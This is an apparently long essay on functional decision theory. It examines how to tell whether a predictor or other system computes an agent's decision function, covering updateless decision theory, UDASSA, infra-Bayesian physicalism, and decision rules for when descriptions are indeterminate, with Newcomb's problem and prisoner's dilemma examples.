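Suppose a programmer is building a robot to play Newcomb's problem. If the predictor looks only at eye colour, the programmer can give the robot whichever eyes predict one-boxing and then install code that two-boxes. This breaks the correlation between eye colour and choice, so it isn't the kind of correlation that should guide the decision. If the predictor runs the robot's code, installing two-boxing code changes the prediction too. The correlation between prediction and choice survives, so the programmer should install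 code that one-boxes.

This *source-code criterion* avoids much of MacAskill's objection. The programmer needs to know only whether different code in the robot would have led to a different prediction, not which function the predictor's computer is "really" computing or what its printout means. The criterion also excludes the US economy, since nothing she installs in the robot would change how the economy behaves, however well the two happen to match.

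But it may exclude too much. FDT is supposed to link calculators that humans and aliens built independently, and by the same reasoning it should link an agent to a twin who arose by chance on another planet. Reprogramming the agent would not change the twin, so it would break the correlation between them. We could reply that the programmer is choosing code for both at once, but then we have to say which systems her choice covers, which brings back the question of which systems run the same algorithm.

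The programmer's choice affects the prediction only if she makes it before the predictor looks at the code. Under CDT, too, she should install code that one-boxes at that stage. The disagreement between CDT and FDT is about an agent who is already standing in front of the boxes and can't go back and reprogram herself.

Another defender of FDT rejected the slogan about source code for a related reason. An FDT agent chooses only what her code outputs, not which code she runs. One example is a being that inspects code directly and rewards only agents who take whichever option comes first in the alphabet *because* it comes first. A programmer who expected to meet this being should install alphabetical decision theory. An FDT agent who meets it can agree that alphabetical code would have been useful, but no choice she makes will earn her the reward.

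Heighn objects that the new criterion solves a problem FDT never had. The criterion was partly meant for predictors who have only watched the agent's past behaviour. Such a predictor doesn't compute her function, so the official definition of subjunctive dependence seemed not to apply. In Heighn's example, the predictor has seen the agent play Newcomb's problem 100 times and fills box B if she took one box in more than half of those games. The predictor's records are effects of her earlier choices, and her earlier selves computed the same function as she does now. If that function returns "one-box", it also did so in the earlier games and she gets the million, whereas if it returns "two-box", she gets $1,000.

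Heighn knows of no important decision problem that the new criterion covers but the official definition does not. He also objects that the criterion mentions only predictors, though dependence need not involve prediction. He credits Soares with noticing that an agent who always faced this record-keeping predictor could do even better by one-boxing slightly more than half the time. Box B would always be full, and her average winnings would approach $1,000,500.

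This defence works only if the agent's earlier selves computed the function she computes now, and after 100 games she may have changed her mind about how to play. The proponent of the source-code criterion raised this case in reply, and argued that an agent who is free to change her strategy should not regard the predictions as depending on her. Heighn answered that the dependence is then weaker or absent on either definition. That seems correct, but both of them still need a standard for how much an agent can change and still have the same function.

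### Could the arrows be subjective?

One of Heighn's readers thought FDT gets the relation between functions and brains backwards. A brain carries out a physical process, and we can use a mathematical function to describe what it would have done with various inputs. On this view, the brain's behaviour determines which function describes it, so the function can't determine the behaviour. Heighn answered that a brain implements a decision procedure, which determines what the body does.

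If the reader is right, the function is part of the agent's description of the world, not part of the world. This need not defeat FDT if, as Demski suggested in reply to MacAskill, the dependence structure is subjective in the way a Bayesian's *prior* (her starting probabilities) is. An FDT agent would approach Newcomb's problem with her own graph and her own prior, and FDT would tell her what to do given both.

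MacAskill's conclusion that FDT gives no determinate answer would then be true only in the sense that it is also true of expected utility theory. Neither theory recommends an act until someone specifies the agent's view of the world. Once she has drawn her dependency graph, FDT gives a definite recommendation.

The comparison with priors is weakest on how disagreements respond to evidence. Suppose two people disagree about how often a bent coin lands heads. If neither has ruled out the truth, enough tosses will bring them close to agreement. Suppose instead that two FDT agents know everything about how a predictor's program works, including that it skips some steps of their own reasoning. One of them counts the program as computing her function, so she takes one box, while the other does not and takes both. They expect the same printouts and the same contents in box B, so nothing they could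 observe would bring them closer to agreement.

If graphs are subjective, bad ones are also harder to criticise. An agent could draw an arrow from her decision function to her eye colour, and then one-box against a predictor who looks only at eyes. FDT was supposed to explain why this is a mistake. But if the arrows are up to her, FDT's defenders can only call her graph eccentric, unless they add rules about which graphs are reasonable. Bayesians face a similar demand for rules about priors, but they at least have the laws of probability, which every prior must obey. Demski points to simplified formal models in which an agent's alternatives come from what it can prove about its own code. The structure is well defined in those models, so the arrows are not always up to the agent, but this applies only to agents whose code is included in the problem.

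Demski himself does not treat the comparison with priors as a full defence, and concedes that "greater indeterminacy is still worse".

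## Can a formal theory locate a computation in the physical world?

The formal models that Demski mentions grew out of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). In these models, something depends on an agent's choice if and only if she can prove that it does.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treats the physical universe as a program that calls the agent's program as a subroutine. When the agent receives an input, she looks for the places where the world program calls her program on that input, and works out how the rest of the run would go for each output her program could return. The world program may also call a different program that always returns the same output as hers, returns only the first bit of it, or agrees with hers on some inputs. Dai counts these cases too, because the agent's output has logical consequences for the outputs of those programs. The mergesort player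 and the simulation with swapped labels therefore pose no problem, provided the agent can work out how their outputs relate to her own.

Usually she can't work this out with certainty, so Dai gives her a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which estimates how likely each history of the world program is for each output she might return. His example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100, which is all she has. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, an agent who is willing to pay ends up with $5,050 on average, and one who refuses ends up with $100. With an imperfect predictor, she should still be willing to pay if her willingness raises her chance of getting the $10,000 on tails by more than one percentage point.

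Dai leaves the predictor's code out of his world program, and the agent has to examine that code and judge how accurate the predictor is. UDT would handle the inexact predictor that Bentham's Bulldog asks about in this way. The agent gets a probability, but from a subroutine that Dai did not know how to write. He calls the treatment of mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a later version, in which the agent evaluates whole mappings from inputs to outputs before she looks at her input:

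$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here *E* is a possible history, *U*(*E*) is its value, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is its probability if the agent's mapping is *f*. FDT calls *f* a decision function. Deciding what *M* should be now includes deciding who else computes *f*, or something close to it.

### A Newcomb program in two lines

Proof-based versions of UDT, which people developed on LessWrong from 2010 on, replace the intuition subroutine with a search for proofs. Let *A* be the agent's program and *W* the world program, which returns her winnings. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor takes two lines:

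```
box_B = 1000000 if A() == "one-box" else 0
return box_B + (1000 if A() == "two-box" else 0)
```

The agent knows both texts and searches for theorems of the form "if *A*() = *a*, then *W*() = *u*". She can easily find one for each action. If *A* returns "one-box", the first line puts $1,000,000 in box B and the second adds nothing, so *W* returns 1,000,000. If *A* returns "two-box", the box is empty and *W* returns 1,000. She compares the two figures and takes one box.

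Nobody has told her that the predictor implements her algorithm. If we change what the first line calls, the proofs change with it.

| The first line fills box B if | One-boxing yields | Two-boxing yields | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* returns "one-box" | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | one-boxes |
| a rewritten copy of *A* returns "one-box" | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | one-boxes |
| a program that always returns the opposite of *A* returns "two-box" | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | one-boxes |
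| a program that picks the first option in the alphabet returns "one-box" | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | two-boxes |

The alphabetical program, which might have counted as the FDT agent's twin, causes no difficulty here because the agent can prove that the program returns "one-box" without assuming anything about her own output. She therefore treats the million as already there.

### Spurious proofs

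These theorems use the "if" of formal logic, which makes "if *P*, then *Q*" true whenever *P* is false. So if the agent won't one-box, "if *A*() = one-box, then *W*() = 0" is true, and it stays true with any other number in place of 0. Such a statement is true only because the agent won't one-box, and a proof of it is called *spurious*.

A spurious proof can lead an agent to act in the way that makes the proof correct. Suppose the agent acts on the first pair of theorems she finds, one for each act. Let *S* be the statement "if *A*() = one-box, then *W*() = 0, and if *A*() = two-box, then *W*() = 1,000".

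1. Suppose there is a proof of *S*, and the agent finds it before any competing proof.
2. She compares 0 with 1,000 and takes both boxes.
3. *S* is then true. Its first half holds because she doesn't one-box, and its second half holds because two-boxing really does yield $1,000.
4. If the formal system can verify this reasoning, it proves "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true". By Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, it therefore proves *S*.

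An agent who searches in an unlucky order will therefore leave $999,000 behind, without having made a mistake in logic.

One remedy is to add a rule that if she ever proves she won't perform some act, she performs it at once. Such a proof would then have a false conclusion, so a system that proves only truths can't contain such a proof. This blocks the spurious proof above, because its conclusion and the non-spurious theorem that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 would together prove that she won't one-box.

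*Modal UDT* deals with the problem by searching in a fixed order. The agent ranks the possible results from best to worst. For each result in turn, she checks each act for a proof that it leads to that result, and she performs the first act that has one. If she finds no proof, she performs a default act. The name comes from provability logic, a modal logic with a symbol for "it is provable that". No real machine could carry out the agent's search, because it has no time limit, but a computer can work out what she would do in problems that we can state in this logic.

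In Newcomb's problem, she first looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. A proof that two-boxing yields this amount would make her two-box and get $1,000, so the system would have proved something false. A proof that one-boxing yields it would also have a false conclusion, because she would one-box and get $1,000,000. She finds neither and moves on to $1,000,000, where she finds the genuine proof about one-boxing. Whenever she acts on a proof, she makes its "if" clause true, so she gets the result it states. A spurious proof about a worse result can't mislead her, because she acts before she reaches it.

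### Who wrote the world program?

We can see what the proofs assume if we replace the first line of the program with `box_B = 0`. The agent now proves that two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing, so she takes both boxes. A good predictor would have foreseen this and left the box empty, so her world program correctly describes everything that happens. An agent who starts from the original two lines takes one box and finds the million, so her program also describes everything correctly.

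The two programs differ over what the predictor would have done if the agent had chosen differently. FDT needed a fact about implementation to answer that question. Here, someone has to answer it before the search for proofs begins, by writing `A()` in the first line instead of `0`. Dai acknowledges that the agent does what we want in the physical world only if we have faithfully translated our preferences about that world into preferences about a program, and he lists this translation as a second major open problem.

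We could try to avoid the choice by making the world program a complete simulation of physics, with no line that mentions the agent. If the predictor's computer tracks the agent's program, we should then be able to prove this as a theorem about the simulation, and we should not be able to prove the same of a rock. The idea is attractive because it would make implementation a mathematical question.

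But a simulation of a deterministic world takes no input and always runs the same way. An outside observer with enough time could compute the whole history, including the contents of box B, and would then find nothing that depends on the agent's choice. The agent can still find dependence because she is part of the world she is reasoning about and can't compute her own act before she has finished searching. So on this approach, what depends on a choice varies with what a particular reasoner has not yet proved.

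She also needs to know which program she is. An artificial agent may be able to read its own code, but a person has no code to read. If a brain runs both a detailed program and a coarser one, as Chalmers expects, the theorems don't determine which one to call *A*.

### Charging for the description

Another approach is to allow every way of finding a computation in physics, but give less weight to the ones that take longer to describe. UDASSA can deal with implementation this way. *Summary of UDASSA* explains the name as the universal distribution (UD) plus the absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA). According to Issawiki's *UDASSA*, Dai first proposed the theory on the everything-list mailing list and later gave it up in favour of UDT, and Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. The programmer Hal Finney also developed it.

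The *universal distribution* assigns each pattern of information a weight equal to the probability that a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, outputs that pattern when fed random bits. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance of generating it at random, so the shortest program that outputs a pattern contributes most to its weight. The weight is roughly one half to the power of that program's length (Finney 2008, *Re: MGA 1*). The *absolute self-selection assumption* is that you should think of your present experience as a random draw from all experiences, according to these weights.

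Finney and Dai were interested in which observers we should expect to be, and FDT was not yet on the scene. But their weights also give a graded answer to Putnam. To output the states of a computation that some object carries out, a program can simulate physics, find the object and read off the states. The weight of the computation in that object is then about

$$2^{-(\ell_{\text{physics}}+\ell_{\text{location}}+\ell_{\text{reading}})},$$

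where each ℓ is a length in bits. The figures below are invented, but they show how the comparison works.

| Object and computation | Physics | Location | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, a person's decision-making | 1,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 3,400 |
| Rock, the same decision-making | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,400 |
| Printout, ten yes-or-no choices | 1,000 | 400 | 20 | 1,420 |
| Lump of clay, the same ten choices | 1,000 | 400 | 30 | 1,430 |

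As with Aaronson's waterfall, the instructions for reading the rock have to contain the whole computation, which here takes a million bits. The brain's weight is more than 10^300,000 times the rock's, so we can ignore the rock.

The clay is much harder to ignore because sorting its ten dents into two groups takes only ten extra bits, which gives it about a thousandth of the printout's weight. Weighting by length is therefore better at excluding false matches for large computations than for small ones. This matters for FDT because, if Soares is right, the decision algorithm that two players need to share may be very small.

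Counting the bits needed to locate an object also has the odd effect of making its weight in the theory depend on its size. Pointing to something twice as large takes roughly one bit less, so a predictor who rebuilt the simulator at twice the size, with bigger components, would roughly double its weight. The change in size gives the agent no reason to treat the prediction as depending more on her choice.

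### Which universal machine?

The length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. The standard reply is that any universal machine can imitate any other, given a translating program. If the translators between two machines are each 1,000 bits long, the length of any pattern's shortest program differs by at most 1,000 bits between them. LessWrong's *UDASSA* makes the related point that the theory's likelihood ratio against a rival way of weighting observers has a bound that depends only on how complicated the rival is.

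The gap between the brain and the rock is 998,000 bits, and changing the machine could alter it by at most 2,000, which is too little to reverse their order. But changing the machine could easily reverse the order of the printout and the clay. In the giving game, the two ways of grouping the voltages might differ by a bit or two, and the choice of machine would decide which was simpler. So when sensible descriptions compete, choosing a machine amounts to choosing between them.

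A one-bit difference in length can also change an agent's decision. When a coin toss settled what is in box B, the two opposite readings of the box as her function had to cancel. Suppose she used the weights, scaled to add up to one, to judge what depends on her. If the reading on which "full" stands for "one-box" is one bit shorter, it gets twice the weight of the other, and one-boxing comes out $332,333 ahead. On a machine that makes the other reading one bit shorter, two-boxing comes out $334,333 ahead. The right answer is that the box doesn't depend on her at all, but comparing lengths cannot give that answer.

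*Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney, 2005) discusses a different difficulty, raised earlier by Dai. The universal distribution gives zero probability to a device that could determine whether any given program ever stops. This seems too confident unless we are absolutely certain that no such device can exist.

### What could the physical world have failed to notice?

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel want to do without instructions for reading a computation off an object. Such instructions are a kind of *bridge rule*, which connects a physical theory to an agent's observations and actions. Kosoy and Appel point out that a bridge rule for a random clump of dust takes about as many bits to state as one for a robot. An agent who relies on description length therefore starts out thinking it about as plausible that she is the dust as that she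 is the robot, and she needs a lot of data to rule out the dust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term *naturalized induction* for the general problem of learning a model of the world that includes oneself.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) replaces bridge rules with a test. A computation is running if the physical world would have had to be different for the computation to have a different result, and it is not running if nothing in the world depends on that result. For example, when a working calculator multiplies 7 by 9, its display depends on the answer, so the computation is running.

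Let Γ be the set of *computational universes*, each of which gives a result for every program under consideration. Most of them give wrong results, but the agent doesn't yet know which. Let Φ be the set of possible physical states. The agent's hypothesis Θ describes which combinations of computational universe and physical state she considers possible. It may contain many probability distributions, without ranking them by likelihood. The agent judges each policy by the worst of these distributions, which is the "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory.

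The *bridge transform* adds a third item, a set α of computational universes that are indistinguishable given the physical state. A program is running if its result is the same in every universe in α, but if the results differ, it isn't running, or at least not completely.

Suppose the only program is the agent's decision function in Newcomb's problem, which returns either "one" or "two", and the only physical fact is whether a printout shows ONE or TWO.

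| What the agent believes | Combinations she allows | Is her function running? |
|---|---|---|
| The printout shows what her function returns | (one, ONE), (two, TWO) | yes |
| The printout shows the opposite | (one, TWO), (two, ONE) | yes |
| The printout shows ONE regardless | (one, ONE), (two, ONE) | not necessarily |
| The printout shows ONE regardless, and her function returns "one" | (one, ONE) | yes |

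In symbols, let θ assign probabilities to triples (*y*, α, *x*), where *y* is a computational universe and *x* a physical state. The probabilities may add up to less than 1. Then θ belongs to the bridge transform Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

$$\theta(y,\alpha,x)>0 \ \text{ only if }\ y\in\alpha,$$

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{y\in\alpha}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_{*}\,\theta\ \in\ \Theta\quad\text{for every function } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma.$$

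We read the second condition from right to left. We replace each computational universe *y* with another, *s*(*y*), leave α and *x* unchanged, and delete any triple whose new universe is not in α. We then drop α from the remaining triples, and the original hypothesis must allow the result.

Suppose a printout shows what her function returns. If her function weren't running, α would contain both "one" and "two". Swapping "one" for "two" in the triple ("one", α, ONE) would then give (two, ONE), which she considers impossible. So α can contain only "one", and the function is running. If the printout instead shows ONE regardless of what the function returns, the same swap gives a combination that she allows, and the function need not be running.

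The test needs no mapping from physical states to computational ones, so critics such as Putnam and Searle have no mapping to construct. Reversing the labels on the printout does not affect the test. The ten dents in the clay would be the same whatever the agent's function returned, so the clay need not be computing that function.

### Results for partial matches and finer descriptions

Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform also gives a sensible answer when the physical evidence is only statistical. For a program with two possible results, let φ(0) and φ(1) be the probabilities of the physical states given each result. The highest probability that the program is *not* running is

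$$1-d_{TV}\big(\varphi(0),\varphi(1)\big),$$

where *d*_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses, the distance is 0.98, so there is at most a 2% chance that nothing in the prediction is running her function. With one who is right 60% of the time, the distance is 0.2, and the chance could be as high as 80%. This gives FDT something it lacked, a measure of partial dependence that doesn't require the predictor to use the agent's method.

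Another result is that an agent who moves from a description in terms of tables and chairs to one in terms of atoms may discover that more computations are running, but never has to withdraw one she had already found. If the extra detail depends on computations only through the coarser facts, it makes no difference to which ones are running. She can therefore use the most detailed physics she has without first deciding which level of description is right.

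A description that is too coarse can hide a computation. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a programmer has swapped the labels on the printout, and thinks both possibilities are equally likely. If she combines them in a single hypothesis about the printout, she can't infer anything from the printout about what her function returned, and the function need not count as running. If her description of the physical state includes the wiring, the function counts as running whether or not the labels were swapped. Kosoy and Appel avoid the problem for separate hypotheses by applying the transform to each one before combining them.

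The theory also agrees with ordinary decision-making, as it should, when there is a clear boundary between an agent and an environment that responds only to what she does. In that case, her program counts as running on exactly the histories that occur, and each policy gets the same expected loss as usual. In general, the agent evaluates a policy by keeping only the possibilities in which her program follows it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes this as functional decision theory. Unlike Dai's theory, the theory here doesn't hold an agent responsible for copies of her with false memories, because she couldn't learn anything if she didn't trust her memory.

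### Are the facts about what is running objective?

The weak point for FDT is the case where the printout shows ONE regardless and the agent already knows that her function returns "one". Her function now counts as running, although no physical fact has changed, because she no longer considers it possible for the function to return something else while the printout shows ONE. In Kosoy's simpler example, the universe always counts as running 2 + 2 because you know what 2 + 2 is.

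Ordinary probabilities don't help. If the agent gives "one" and "two" exactly a 50% chance each, then moving all of the probability to "one" produces a distribution that her hypothesis doesn't contain, so her function counts as running no matter what the printout shows. Kosoy therefore thinks the theory needs infra-Bayesian uncertainty, since with ordinary probabilities more or less every program is always running. That last claim is Putnam's conclusion, though here it follows from a fact about the agent's beliefs.

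Kosoy and Appel ask whether this makes it subjective which computations are running. They suggest that it may not, because an agent who has learned a mathematical fact is part of the physical world, so the world now contains that fact. Anyone else who knows that she is rational and that she has learned the fact should agree that the world contains it. Kosoy and Appel say only that there is "possibly" a sense in which the matter is objective, and they would like to see a more formal theory. The suggestion also seems too weak for FDT. It shows that a computation is running in the agent's head, but FDT requires a way to tell whether it is running in the predictor's computer.

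The agent's beliefs also determine whether something merely correlated with her function's output counts as running the function. Suppose she thinks that her function would return "two" only if her eyes were blue. The transform will then count her eye colour as running her function, and she will one-box against a predictor who looks only at eyes. IBP has a partial defence, because its agent is assumed to know her own source code, and the correlation between eyes and choices holds across people with different code. Given her own code and a simple account of how genes work, she has no reason to think that her eyes would vary with its output. But this defence requires her to start with sensible hypotheses, and Kosoy and Appel have not yet settled on a prior that would favour them.

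### More computation is always better, and how to avoid saying so

Until 2025, IBP's most serious difficulty was that it strangely restricted what an agent could want. The original transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might always show that it is. As a result, the agent's loss can never go up when more programs run. Suppose she cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Then seeing both must be at least as good as any other outcome, and seeing neither must be at least as bad. More generally, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything, and an extra copy of the agent can never make things worse, however miserable the copy is. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle* and admit that human preferences seem to violate it.

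*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a *conservative* bridge transform. Roughly, the transform keeps only the scenarios in which as little as possible is running. The theory can therefore imply that a program is not running, and an agent can prefer that some programs never run.

A drawback of the conservative transform is that learning more can overturn an earlier conclusion. Suppose there is one physical state and one program with two possible results, and the agent knows nothing about which result is right. The original transform leaves open whether the program is running, while the conservative one implies that it definitely isn't. If the agent then learns the result, the conservative transform implies that the program definitely is running.

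The two transforms also give different results for the printout that shows ONE regardless. The original leaves open whether the agent's function is running, while under the conservative one it is not. The 2025 post suggests looking for a list of properties that only one transform could satisfy. Until someone finds such a list and defends every item on it, an agent who wants to know what is running her function has to choose a transform as well as a hypothesis.

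In 2026, IBP is still mainly a theory of what an agent should conclude from hypotheses she already has. The 2025 post says IBP's biggest hole is that it has no theory of how she would learn them. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that infra-Bayesian learning theory also has problems with *traps*, which are actions whose consequences nobody can undo. One application of IBP, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, uses the bridge transform to ask which copies of an agent exist in a quantum universe, and arrives at a form of the many-worlds interpretation. But several readers who wanted to assess the original post said they couldn't get through the mathematics, so IBP has probably had less scrutiny than such an ambitious theory needs.

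## What should an agent do if several descriptions are equally good?

None of the proposals so far settles every case, so this section assumes that the indeterminacy is real. The agent has to take one box or two. She knows every physical fact about the predictor's computer, but several descriptions of it fit those facts equally well. On some of these *admissible* descriptions, but not all, the computer runs her decision function.

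### Averaging over the descriptions

The simplest response is to average over the descriptions. Let *w* be the total weight, from 0 to 1, that the agent gives to the descriptions on which the other process computes her function. On the remaining descriptions, she treats the process as independent of her choice. The two calculations that follow are illustrations and do not come from the literature.

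In Newcomb's problem, suppose that box B is full if and only if she one-boxes on the matching descriptions, and full with some fixed probability *p* on the others. As with the probability *q* in pragmatic FDT, *p* cancels out, so one-boxing is better when *w* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, that is, when *w* is above 0.001.

A similar comparison gives the threshold of one half in Critch's prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Let *c* be the probability that an independent player cooperates.

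$$\text{cooperate: } 2w + (1-w)\,2c$$

$$\text{defect: } w + (1-w)(1+2c)$$

The difference is 2*w* − 1, so cooperating is better when *w* is above one half.

In both games, the threshold is what the agent is sure to lose by one-boxing or cooperating, divided by what the other party's response is worth to her. In Newcomb's problem she gives up $1,000 for a response worth $1,000,000, so the threshold is 0.001. In the prisoner's dilemma she gives up 1 for a response worth 2, so it is 0.5. If she gave equal weight to 1,000 descriptions in Newcomb's problem, two matching ones would be enough to make her one-box, so MacAskill's objection would hardly affect her choice. In the prisoner's dilemma she needs a majority of the descriptions to match, and a dispute about one of them could change what she does.

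### Does a weight make sense without a fact?

In pragmatic FDT, *q* was the probability that a match really holds, but *w* can't be a probability of that kind if nothing settles whether the match holds. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, points out that an uncertain person can look for evidence and hope for a particular answer, and that both seem out of place once she knows there is no fact to find.

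This difference affects whether an agent should pay for more information. Suppose she is unsure whether the predictor's program computes her function, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. She will one-box, but if she learned that it didn't, she would take both boxes and gain $1,000. She should therefore pay up to $500 to find out. If the matter is indeterminate and she already knows every physical fact, no further information could settle it, so she should pay nothing.

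One way to rescue *w* is to claim that there is always a fact about whether a program computes her function. According to Timothy Williamson's *epistemicism*, a sharp line separates heaps from non-heaps, but nobody can know where it is. If a similar line separates programs that compute her function from programs that don't, *w* is an ordinary probability. However, this rejects MacAskill's premise. Williamson also thinks the line is unknowable because it would have been elsewhere if people had used the word slightly differently. If the line between programs depends on usage in the same way, one-boxing could become irrational because programmers had begun to talk more strictly about functions, which would be strange. Williams makes a similar objection about the word "permissible".

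Williams finds more promise in Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron's view that we can have ordinary uncertainty about something even when the world itself leaves it unsettled. For example, it may be unsettled whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, but we can still think it more or less likely. However, tomorrow's events will settle that question, whereas no future event will settle which description of a program is right.

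Another possibility is that truth comes in degrees. Williams imagines a bower bird that values only blue objects and can add either one blue object or two borderline ones. If each borderline object is blue to degree 0.6, the two count as 1.2 blue objects and the bird should choose them, but at degree 0.4 they count as only 0.8 and it should choose the blue one. Similarly, an agent can set *w* to 0.3 if it is true to degree 0.3 that a process computes her function. She then one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

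But some philosophers think borderline statements are neither true nor false, and a few think they are both. Suppose FDT links an agent to a system whenever it is *true* that the system computes her function. Her choice would then depend on her theory of vagueness. On the first view she has no link to a borderline system, so she two-boxes and defects, while on the second she has a full link, so she one-boxes and cooperates.

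Even if degrees of truth are the right approach, we still need a way to set *w*. We could count descriptions, but the giving game shows how fragile the count is. There were three ways to group the voltages, and the two players matched on only one. On that grouping, giving everything leaves the agent $50 better off than giving nothing, but on the other two it leaves her $100 worse off, so she should give everything only if *w* is above two thirds. Counting the three groupings equally makes *w* one third, so she gives nothing.

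Suppose we split the matching grouping into five versions that differ only in where the line between the middle and high voltages falls. Five of the seven descriptions then match, *w* rises to about 0.71, and she gives everything, although neither player has changed. Weights based on description length would avoid counting descriptions, but they depend on the choice of universal machine.

She could admit that no value of *w* is correct and act on the midpoint, 0.5. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, criticises a similar rule for people who represent a belief as a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 80%. If they bet as though the probability were 45%, they commit to exact odds, which are as hard to justify as the exact probability they wanted to avoid. The midpoint also makes her exactly indifferent in the prisoner's dilemma, so a bonus of 0.01 for cooperating would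 settle her choice, though a bonus that small doesn't seem to resolve a disagreement between two equally good descriptions.

### Rules that do without weights

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, looks for decision rules that don't require averaging over outcomes. His example is Alpha, a man who cares only about himself and is about to enter a strange machine. A man called Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. For $100 now, Alpha can buy an investment that will pay Omega thousands. He should invest if he is Omega and spend the money on a party if he isn't. If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, he could average the two outcomes. Williams thinks knowing that the matter is indeterminate gives Alpha no such method.

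A cautious rule requires an act only if it is best on every admissible description. This settles the clear cases. If a predictor runs a faithful simulation, and on every admissible description this computes the agent's function, the agent must one-box. If the predictor looks only at eye colour, and on no admissible description does this compute the agent's function, she must two-box. If one-boxing is best on some admissible descriptions and two-boxing is best on others, the rule requires neither.

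A rule that Brian Weatherson calls *Caprice* permits any act that is best on at least one admissible description. When the descriptions disagree, the agent may take one box or two, and may cooperate or defect. She may two-box even if 999 descriptions out of 1,000 match. Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* holds instead that if an act is permissible on some members of a set of probability functions but not on others, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. Applied to FDT, this view is very close to MacAskill's conclusion and leaves the agent without advice.

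Adding a third option reveals a further disagreement. Suppose she can leave the prisoner's dilemma for a guaranteed payoff of 1.6, and that an independent player would cooperate half the time.

| Act | If the other player computes her function | If not | Average at *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Defect | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Leave | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

An agent who averages will leave. Caprice forbids leaving, because leaving is not the best act on either description. *Maximality* is a more lenient rule, which the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* states for sets of probabilities. Under this rule, an agent prefers one act to another only if the first does better on every member of the set, and it may choose any act as long as it prefers no other act to that one. Maximality permits all three acts.

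Williams accepts the ban on compromise. He holds that if it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive, doctors may give the excellent, expensive treatment or none, but not a cheap, mediocre one. This is hard to believe about the patient or about the game, where an agent who leaves loses at most 0.4 and could gain 0.6.

Isaac Levi adds a second stage to Caprice, in which the agent chooses, roughly, the permitted act with the best worst case. In the original prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth at least 2*c* and defecting at least 1, so the agent cooperates if *c* is above one half. In Newcomb's problem, she one-boxes if *p* is above 0.001. Her choice now depends on what she expects from a process that her choice doesn't affect, although those expectations cancelled out of the average.

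### Picking a description and keeping to it

Caprice lets an agent switch descriptions between choices, which can lose her money under every description. Suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will end up without box A.

1. The agent gives up box A, which is best on the matching descriptions.
2. Someone offers to sell her box A for $500. On the other descriptions this is a $500 profit, so she accepts.
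3. She now has both boxes and is $500 poorer than if she had taken both at the start, whichever description we use.

Williams describes a similar trap, in which Alpha invests and then cancels the deal for half his money back. Williams's solution is for the agent to keep a record. Once she has given up box A, she crosses out the descriptions on which that was not the best act and chooses only by those that remain, so she turns down the offer.

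He also wants the first pick to be random, with each act's chance equal to the share of descriptions on which it is best. This brings back the problem of counting descriptions. When *w* is 0.3, the rules give the following advice.

| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average | one-box | defect |
| Require only what is best on every description | neither act required | neither act required |
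| Caprice | either act | either act |
| Best worst case | one-box if *p* > 0.001 | cooperate if *c* > 0.5 |
| Pick at random and keep to it | one-box with 30% chance | cooperate with 30% chance |

Elga objects to rules that make a choice depend on earlier choices. Two agents might both lack box A, one because she gave it up and the other because nobody offered it to her. If both can now buy it for $500 with the same consequences, it is odd that only the first must refuse. Williams's bold reply, which he calls *mind-making*, is that in giving up box A the first agent made up her mind that the predictor computes her function, so the two agents now have different beliefs.

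Elga thinks this kind of change is irrational under ordinary uncertainty, because putting on a rain poncho is no reason to become confident that it will rain. The objection seems weaker here, because the poncho-wearer can turn out to be wrong about the rain, while nothing can prove the agent wrong about which of several equally good descriptions is correct. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, also argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise belief is a kind of vagueness. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think Elga assumes too much about what rational sequences of choices require. But Bradley, in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, finds a defect shared by the rules of Rinard and two other philosophers, and concludes that the search for an adequate rule is not over.

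FDT faces a difficulty that Alpha doesn't, because the way an agent picks a description is part of how she decides. Suppose two near-copies in a prisoner's dilemma each pick a description by tossing a private coin, so that one player's pick has no bearing on the other's. This removes the reason to cooperate even on the descriptions that count them as computing the same function, because one player's cooperation no longer ensures the other's, and defecting is better by 1.

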